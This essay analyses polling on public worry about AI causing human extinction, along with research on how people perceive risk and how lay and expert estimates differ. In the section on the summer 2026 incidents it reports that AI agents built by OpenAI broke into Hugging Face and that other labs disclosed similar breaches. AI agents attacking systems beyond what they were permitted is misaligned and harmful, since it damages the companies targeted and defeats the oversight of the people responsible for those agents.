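Long-run, comparable data on opinions of AI is rare because most surveys ask their questions only once, according to Our World in Data. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of Americans, published by GovAI, provides an early baseline. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", roughly meaning machines that outperform typical people at almost all paid work. Of the respondents, 12% said its effect would be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21% said it would be bad on balance. Out of 15 global risks, respondents rated harm from AI within ten years among the less likely and less damaging. More people supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%).

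The 12% can't be treated as the start of a trend, because later pollsters asked different questions. Since April 2023, however, YouGov has used the same wording for its question about the end of the human race. From the end of 2024, the table also shows the share of respondents who expected AI's effects on society to be negative.

| Interviews | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
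|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| End of 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and MarketingProfs reports the 36% figure. Both 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025), and the latest is from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

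The surveys since late 2024 each had about 1,100 respondents, so a difference of five or six points between two of them could be chance. Swings of this size appear in the share expecting positive effects on society, which was 26% in June 2025, 32% that August, 26% in January 2026 according to YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), and 31% in the spring. The six-point rise in extinction worry between March and June 2025 is therefore only just large enough to take seriously. The ten-point fall from April 2023 to the end of 2024 and the nine-point recovery by spring 2026 are much less likely to be chance.

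Americans were about as worried in spring 2026 as they had been three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable. YouGov's first polls came just after technology leaders had called for a pause in AI development, and the CAIS statement followed weeks later. Worry may have faded as people forgot these warnings, or as they got used to chatbots that weren't very frightening. The polls don't show which explanation is right, but either would mean that part of the worry of 2023 lasted less than two years.

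The share of people who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% in November 2023 to 38% in spring 2026. Most of that fall was matched by a rise in the share who were unsure, from 11% to 18%, while concern rose by only two points.

It is easy to mistakenly include results from slightly different questions in a series like this. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Adding this figure to the table would create a dip between the 43% and 45% readings that may reflect only the difference in wording.

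### Whether extinction worry follows the general mood

In the first half of 2025, fear of extinction seemed to rise along with negativity about AI in general. Between March and June, YouGov found that worry about extinction rose by six points and the share of people expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose by seven. The shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by about five points. A worsening of people's general opinion of AI would explain all of these increases.

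Answers to other questions hardly changed. The share of workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026, while worry about extinction fell and recovered by about ten points. In March 2025 YouGov also asked people to choose words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Both figures were the same in spring 2026, although the share of the public worried about extinction had risen by eight points.

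Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities nationwide rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. People seem to have become more pessimistic about AI's effects on society, including the risk of extinction, but no more worried about their own jobs. Worry about extinction therefore didn't simply move with every other complaint about AI, though six readings are too few to say much about what it did move with.

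### Before and after the incidents

The summer of 2026 was a natural test of these attitudes. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other laboratories then disclosed similar breaches. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development. If people had been unmoved because the danger was only theoretical, news of AI agents attacking a real company should have changed their attitudes.

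Every American could see this news, so there is no comparison group, and the best available evidence comes from polls that asked the same question before and after it. The question's wording is the same across each row below. A dash means the published accounts give no matching figure.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names AI among three likely causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, about nine months later |
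| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| Extinction from AI is likely (The Argument) | 27%, May–June 2026 | – |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Public First) | – | 63%, September 2026 |
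| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | 73%, September 2026 |

The polls that produced the biggest headlines are the least useful for measuring change over time. Public First, a London firm, interviewed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, at the height of the warnings. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk, though the three answers included in that figure add up to 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. These results don't show that anyone became more afraid, because there is no earlier poll with the same wording to compare them with.

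Such headlines also predate the incidents. Android Central (2025) reported an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo as showing that most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day. In that poll, 61% also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two views can be consistent, since AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, but probably few respondents had reasoned this way.

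In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general. The lower figure in September, 73%, doesn't show that worry fell, because that question was about concern for human survival. The share who were "very concerned" was 38% both times.

Comparisons between questions with matching wording suggest that the incidents affected ideas about extinction more than overall opinion of AI. Many more people named AI as a likely cause of extinction, yet Quinnipiac University Poll describes its harm-or-good result as "little changed" since March. If people feared extinction only because they disliked AI, one would expect dislike to have grown too. The evidence is limited because the two surveys used different samples and questions, and answers to open-ended questions shift especially easily with the news.

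Opinions on data centres show more clearly that one attitude to AI can change without the others changing. Between the two waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most respondents took part in both waves, so a change in the sample can't explain the result. The interviews ended on 19 July, before most of the news about the incidents, so the survey can't show how that news affected opinion.

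### Liberals and conservatives

The change among liberals is the largest in the table. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a 19-point rise since 2023, while conservatives hardly moved. Even with only 300 liberals in each poll, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than eight or nine points. But the comparison starts in 2023, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came after the incidents. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed, the rise would add only about five points to the national figure. So a fairly flat national series can hide a large shift in one group, much as it can hide individuals who switch sides.

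After YouGov's 2023 poll, one commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* guessed that AI risk would eventually become a liberal issue. Another warned that people's answers about an unfamiliar idea are "very easily swayed" and would not affect how they voted.

Party cues are one plausible cause. President Trump has dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity, which gives his supporters a reason to doubt them and his opponents a reason to take them seriously. What people think of those giving the warnings may also matter. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious also found that people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they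 worried about catastrophe, so persuading someone that the danger is real may add little to their support for rules.

The size of the political gap depends on how strong an answer the pollster counts. In the Public First poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from the same week, reports that views did not closely follow age or party. AI was not yet as partisan an issue as climate change.

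If the gap between the parties widens, worry about AI may become more stable. People who follow their party on an issue hear the same arguments again and again, and changing their minds would put them at odds with their friends. Their views would be stable partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How long the effect of the news lasts

Polls from September can't show whether the summer's events had a lasting effect, because those events were still getting heavy news coverage. In Britain, too, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in the same week as the warnings. To find out whether the effect lasted, pollsters would have to repeat the same questions in a month with little AI news. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, YouGov again asked Americans the question about society (*Do you think that the effects of AI on society will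 be...?*, 2026). That question helps track the general mood, but September's results suggest that fear of extinction can change when the general mood doesn't, so the extinction question needs repeating as well.

The decline after 2023 is a reason to expect worry to fade somewhat again. It may fade less this time, because the 2023 warnings were about future systems, while those of 2026 followed real break-ins. If further incidents keep the subject in the news, people will have no quiet period to forget, and it will be hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of the break-ins.

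### What a talk can change

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard a whole argument rather than the fragments people get from the news. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, for instance that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares could match answers from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

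The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from about 51% to 57%. The median makes the effect look larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. The median therefore jumped by 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

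Those who had heard least about the subject moved most.

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers would predict this, since newcomers have few considerations to average. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk and differed only afterwards. But the groups are small, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Participants also reported their prior familiarity only at the end, when some of those shaken by the talk may have decided that they had known less than they thought.

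The audience was self-selected, so its reaction is weak evidence of how the general public would react. Forty people answered before the event but not after it, and some may have left because the argument didn't convince them. Others may have given a higher number out of politeness to the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. All of these would make the talk look more persuasive than it was, but the audience also started at 50%, which left it less room to rise than most Americans would have.

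Even among newcomers, estimates rose, and confidence in them rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between the two as evidence of real changes in belief, and they may be right, but people often feel surer of a view just after hearing a fluent case for it. The second survey took place that same evening, so nobody knows how many still held the new view a week later.

In national polls, people who say they know a lot about AI or who use it often tend to be more worried about extinction. At the end of 2024, 49% of Americans who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall, according to MarketingProfs. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This correlation doesn't establish that worry will spread as more people learn about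 AI, because people who already find AI alarming may read more about it, and some respondents claim knowledge they don't have and pick strong answers to everything.

### Testing counter-arguments and delay

The Harvard audience heard both sides at the same event, so the survey can't separate the effect of the talk from that of the objections. YouGov's experiment with questions about a pause tested the critics' case separately, and adding it made almost no difference to support. But a single sentence is a weak test of counter-argument, and supporting a pause is not the same as fearing extinction.

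A better experiment would randomly assign people to read the case for the danger, the case against it, both, or an article on another subject. The researchers would question everyone immediately afterwards and again a month later. The unrelated article is needed because the news may change everyone's views during that month, as these invented figures show.

| Think extinction is a real possibility | Before | Same day | A month later |
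|---|---|---|---|
| Read the case for the danger | 30% | 42% | 37% |
| Read an unrelated article | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| Difference | 0 | 12 points | 4 points |

Only a third of the original 12-point effect lasted the month. The first row shows seven points remaining, but three of those came from the news, which moved the other group by the same amount. If the group that read both sides ended up close to the group that read neither, a competent reply would be enough to cancel the alarm. If it stayed well above that group, the argument for the danger would still have an effect after a rebuttal, as well as after a month's delay.

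## Whether the public overestimates AI risk out of dread

A worry can last for years despite counter-arguments and still be mistaken. The public may be wrong about AI because people supposedly overestimate dangers that are dreadful and unfamiliar, as an AI catastrophe would be. This explanation combines two findings from 1970s research on how people judge hazards, one about how many deaths people think a hazard causes and the other about how risky it seems to them. A hazard can seem very risky even to someone who thinks it kills hardly anyone.

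### Judged and actual deaths

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people recruited through an advertisement in an Oregon student newspaper how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. To give a sense of scale, they told one group that motor-vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year. The table compares that group's average estimates with official statistics. The last column compares each estimate with the group's typical estimate for causes that kill about as many people.

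| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Judged deaths per year | Judged, relative to causes of similar frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 2.0 times |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 1.8 times |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.3 times |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 1.8 times |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 times |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.3 times |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.5 times |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.5 times |

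People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, with the switch at about 800 deaths a year. How dramatic a cause was had little to do with this. They put the number of murders at less than half the true figure, even though murder is dramatic.

The effect of drama shows up only after allowing for that pattern. Estimates of deaths from homicide, floods and tornadoes were then about twice as high as those for other causes of similar frequency, while estimates for diabetes were about a third as high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 184 days of the local newspaper, they found 9.6 times as many reports of homicides as of suicides, though suicide killed more people, and no reports of deaths from diabetes. The number of deaths the newspaper reported predicted these relative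 errors better than any of the seven other measures they tried.

The eight measures did not include dread. The closest was the number of people who typically die in one episode, which also helped predict the errors. Lightning, which is sudden and frightening, got a lower estimate than most causes that kill about as many people. So the best-known evidence that people misjudge death rates is mainly evidence about news and memory. Even that is disputed. *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds* (Pachur, 2024) revisits the 1978 conclusions.

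### Dread and the unknown

The concept of dread comes from the psychometric paradigm, a second line of work by the same Oregon group. It explains perceived risk by how people rate hazards on qualities such as dread and unfamiliarity. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to skiing, on nine qualities. These included whether those exposed had chosen the risk and could control it, whether it was new, whether it killed people singly or in large numbers, and whether people could think about it calmly or felt dread.

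The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard and looked at which qualities tended to occur together. Hazards that seemed involuntary also tended to seem uncontrollable, for example, so a factor analysis could replace the nine qualities with two factors. Paul Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) extended the method to 81 hazards and 18 qualities. A hazard scores high on the dread factor if people consider it uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on the unknown-risk factor if people consider it new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both factors and bicycles on neither. The higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier people rated it and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

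*Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1981) compares how three lay groups and 15 professional risk assessors ranked the same 30 activities from most risky (1) to least risky (30). The experts ranked them differently from the lay groups.

| Activity | League of Women Voters | Students | Members of a business and service club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
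| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths per year, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. League members rated nuclear power the riskiest activity even though they estimated that it caused about 20 deaths in an average year, their lowest figure for anything on the list and well below the technical estimate of roughly 100. For a disastrous year, they expected about a hundred times as many deaths as in an average one. They based their rating on what might happen in a bad year, whereas the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean the usual number of deaths.

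High perceived risk and an overestimated probability are therefore separate things, for AI as much as for nuclear power.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised a different objection in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) and elsewhere. The two factors explain most of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, but only after researchers average everyone's ratings. He estimated that they explain roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation among individuals.

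Dread could explain why people see AI as riskier than cycling without explaining why some people fear AI more than others do. Suppose, in a hypothetical survey, that people give AI an average of 6 out of 7 for both dread and risk, and give bicycles 2 for both. The average risk ratings rise with the average dread ratings, but the people who dread AI most may still rate its risk no higher than everyone else does.

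### Where AI belongs on the two factors

Brauner and colleagues drew on the psychometric paradigm for their German study but did not measure dread or unfamiliarity, so their results cannot show where AI falls on those two factors.

Cloud computing is the closest technology to AI with measured scores. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Risk Perception of Cloud Computing Services*, Elena and Johnson (2015) surveyed 81 laypeople and 37 experts in Britain about ten cloud services, such as online storage, and three familiar technologies, such as mobile phones. Elena and Johnson again found a dread factor and an unknown-risk factor among the laypeople. They report that the two factors explain 46% of the variance in perceived risk, though their printed test statistic implies about 73%. Dread was a much stronger predictor than unknown risk.

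The dread factor in the online storage study consists mostly of three ratings: how likely a security incident was, how bad its effects would be and how much people worried about it. These ratings are so close to perceived risk that it is nearly circular to say the factor predicts perceived risk. Dread might also result from believing a technology is dangerous, rather than cause that belief. The study also reveals little about AI, because few people expect online storage to kill them.

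AI's position on the factors is mostly a matter of inference from its features, and these depend on which AI one means.

| Quality | A chatbot or similar product | An AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Do people choose to be exposed? | Often | No |
| Can they control the danger? | Partly, by not using the product | No |
| How many could die at once? | Few | Anything up to everyone |
| Is it new? | Less so every year | It has never happened |
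| Do scientists understand it? | In part | They disagree about whether it can happen |

By these features, an AI catastrophe belongs near nuclear war on dread and far above it on unfamiliarity. A chatbot is closer to a fault-prone household appliance. A pollster who asks only about "AI" will get answers that mix views of both, and the mixture will change as people get used to the products. The ratings in the table are informed guesses. To check them, a researcher could have the same people rate AI catastrophe, chatbots and nuclear power on the original scales.

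### Five predictions

If dread explains public worry about AI catastrophe, five things should follow.

1. People should call the danger high. Most do, as the 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll shows. In the German study, however, the public rated the destruction of humanity (+42 on a scale from −100 to +100) as less risky than AI that supervises people's private lives (+67).
2. People should want strict regulation. They do, and 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even at the price of slower development.
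3. Laypeople should give higher probabilities than experts. The evidence is mixed. College graduates' median for extinction from AI lay between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' in percentages and far below both in odds, while the median among US adults was higher than either.
4. The danger should be on people's minds. Elena and Johnson expect the public and the media to talk a lot about any hazard that scores high on both factors. By September 2026 they were certainly talking about AI, but it still ranked near the bottom of voters' priorities. This fits badly, though nuclear war, which people dread as much as anything, also ranks low.
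5. Reassurance should have little effect. Hardly anyone has tested this for AI. But in YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, although nobody had shown in the meantime that AI was safe. Dread of nuclear power lasted for decades.

Only the first two predictions clearly hold for AI, and they would hold for any unpopular technology. The most distinctive prediction is that laypeople will give higher probabilities than experts, and two further studies are relevant to it.

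### AI researchers and the German public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,100 Germans and 119 academics who work on AI rated the same 71 statements. On average, the public saw more risk than the academics (+35 versus +19) and less benefit (−5 versus +15). When judging whether a development was good overall, the public weighted benefits about twice as heavily as risks, and the academics about three times as heavily.

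The public and the academics differed most over whether AI would destroy humanity within ten years. Both leaned towards thinking it would not, but the academics were much surer (−76) than the public (−20). This gap is what we would expect if dread led the public to overestimate the risk, but dread should also produce wide gaps for other frightening developments and narrow gaps for harmless ones.

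| In ten years, AI... | Likely, academics | Likely, public | Gap | Risky, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 56 | +42 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 | 48 | +40 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | 41 | +51 |
| is omniscient | −55 | −15 | 40 | +38 |
| conducts international diplomacy | −31 | −26 | 5 | +50 |
| decides about our death | −38 | −33 | 5 | +51 |

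The gap is nearly as wide for loneliness, which is sad but not catastrophic, and for omniscience, which the public considered more useful than useless. It almost disappears for AI that decides about people's deaths, which sounds as dreadful as anything on the list and which the public rated riskier than extinction. The public seems to have higher expectations than the academics of what AI will be able to do or become, and the gap for extinction may be another example of this. In their earlier analysis of the public's answers, Brauner and colleagues also found no significant relation between how likely people thought a development was and how good or bad they considered it, after controlling for its perceived risks and benefits.

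These comparisons are rough because each person rated only 15 statements, so the academics' average for extinction reflects the views of about 25 people. The public's averages are also closer to the middle of the scale, perhaps partly because people with no idea answered at random. But random answers can't explain the difference on loneliness, where the two groups' averages were on opposite sides of the midpoint.

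It is also unclear whether expertise caused the gap. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk: Myth or Reality?* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine such studies and found little good evidence that expertise changes how people judge risks or makes their judgments more accurate. The experts in such studies were often mostly men, for example, and men tend to rate most hazards as less risky than women do.

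The study by Brauner and colleagues has the same weakness. Men made up 78% of the academics but 48% of the public, and the median ages were about 37 and 51, respectively. Older Germans saw more risk in AI than younger ones, so some of the difference in average risk ratings may come from age and sex. Comparing the academics with laypeople of the same age, sex and education would show how much of the difference remains. Even then, people who expect AI to do good may be more likely to make a career of it.

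### What risk specialists worry about

Another group of experts is far more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. For 18 of them, the average chance they gave of a catastrophe was 10% or more if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

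"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, so these figures can't be compared with estimates of extinction. The figures also can't simply be combined. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because one disaster could count under several headings.

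The answer format may have raised the experts' figures, as percentage scales can for the public. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who had no idea and split the points evenly would give 20 to catastrophe, which is close to the highest averages in the study. The experts presumably did better than that, but any who were unsure would tend towards an even split.

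The sample also leans towards worry. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more concerned than other AI researchers, and they rated severity only for the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that dangers such as misaligned AI have no past cases on which to base a probability.

Saeri and colleagues did not survey the public, so their results can only be compared with surveys that asked different questions. When the experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24% the concentration of power and 22% disinformation. Overreliance on AI came eighth, and 20th when the experts rated severity. Pew's respondents most often named the weakening of human abilities and connections, which is close to overreliance. Both groups worry about false information, but the experts emphasized weapons more,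 while the public emphasized laziness and dependence more.

In the 1970s, laypeople had disasters in mind while experts counted ordinary deaths. With AI, the roles are partly reversed. If dread means attention to rare, uncontrollable disasters, risk specialists show more of it than the public does.

### Judging without a death rate

Lichtenstein and colleagues could call an estimate of 688 tornado deaths wrong because government statisticians had counted 90, but nobody has such a count for human extinction. If a layperson says 15% and an AI researcher says 1%, at least one of them is mistaken, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Whether the public seems to overestimate the risk would also depend on which experts it is compared with, because superforecasters, AI researchers and risk specialists disagree with one another.

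Even in the 1970s, the most famous disagreement between experts and the public was about nuclear power, a hazard without a proper count of deaths. The experts had good figures for car accidents, but their estimate for nuclear power depended on models of accidents that had not happened. Elena and Johnson note that experts who assess a new technology may have to rely on intuition and extrapolation, as laypeople do. The correlation of 0.92 between experts' ratings and deaths shows that they knew the statistics, but it is not evidence that they could judge dangers for which no statistics existed.

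A sceptic can reply that people who misjudge measurable hazards in a known direction should be trusted less about hazards that can't be measured. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, one should subtract two kilos even when there is no other scale to check it against.

Whether people overestimate or underestimate a hazard depends on the size of the risk, so one would need to know roughly how large the risk from AI is before knowing which way to correct public estimates. People overestimated hazards that killed fewer than about 800 people a year in a population of 205 million, and underestimated those that killed more. That threshold is a risk of roughly 0.03% per person over 75 years. If the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is correct, the risk is in the range that people underestimated. If the true chance is 1 in 30 million, it is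 in the range they overestimated.

The other error, giving extra weight to dramatic deaths, raises estimates if one accepts the original result over Pachur's, but the effect is small. People's estimates for tornadoes, floods and homicide were about twice those for comparable causes. Halving the 15% median among US adults would leave 7.5%, still more than the AI experts' 3%. An error of that size also can't explain why graduates' estimates differed by a factor of 600,000 between two answer formats.

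The 1978 list is also a poor guide to catastrophes, because the researchers left out obscure and unfamiliar causes of death and those whose death tolls varied greatly from year to year. An AI catastrophe would be both unfamiliar and extremely irregular.

Asteroids would make a better test, because scientists can estimate the extinction risk they pose. Craters show that impacts large enough to threaten humanity come many millions of years apart, and astronomers can track most of the largest objects. In YouGov's 2023 poll, concern about asteroids was not far below concern about AI, but this doesn't show how likely people think either catastrophe is. A pollster could instead ask the same people for the chance of extinction from an asteroid and from AI, on the same scale. If their median answer for asteroids was 5%, they would be overestimating the risk enormously, and their figure for AI would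 deserve much less weight. If they said one in a million for asteroids and 5% for AI, the sceptic's argument would be much weaker.

### Concerns that a probability leaves out

Slovic, who did as much as anyone to document laypeople's errors about risk, never concluded that the public should defer to experts. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) describe lay views of risk as reasonable and richer than those of experts. Slovic similarly held in 1987 that laypeople sometimes lack information but also care about things that a count of deaths omits, such as whether people agreed to the risk, who profits from it, and whether it could harm future generations.

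Someone who accepts that the chance of extinction from AI is only 0.38% may still object that nobody asked her, that a few companies would collect the profits, and that extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. A forecaster who uses the same estimate might call the risk tolerable. Because they already agree on the probability, a better estimate would not settle their disagreement.

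This defence applies to how much people mind a risk and how strictly they want government to control it, but not to their estimates of its probability. Someone who says that extinction is likely within ten years is making a prediction, and her concern for future generations doesn't make it more accurate.

### Neglect of what has never happened

If people judge a danger by how easily they recall examples, they should underestimate disasters that have never happened. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite geographers' surveys in which people judged floods, earthquakes and similar hazards more accurately when the last major one was recent. Households often buy flood insurance after a flood and let it lapse a few dry years later, although the risk of flooding hasn't changed.

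In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that the public neglects extremely rare catastrophes because they are outside anyone's experience. He adds that sympathy does not grow with the number of victims, so the death of billions may move people little more than the death of thousands. On this account, people dread hazards they can picture, such as a reactor accident, more than those they cannot.

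The public could be overestimating or underestimating AI risk. Films have given people vivid pictures of murderous machines, which should make extinction easier to imagine, and perhaps also easier to dismiss as fiction. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people for causes of extinction, most did not name AI, which looks more like neglect than dread. The share who named it rose after the summer of 2026. That could mean people are neglecting the risk less, or that they are overreacting to headlines, which also raised estimates for tornadoes in 1978.
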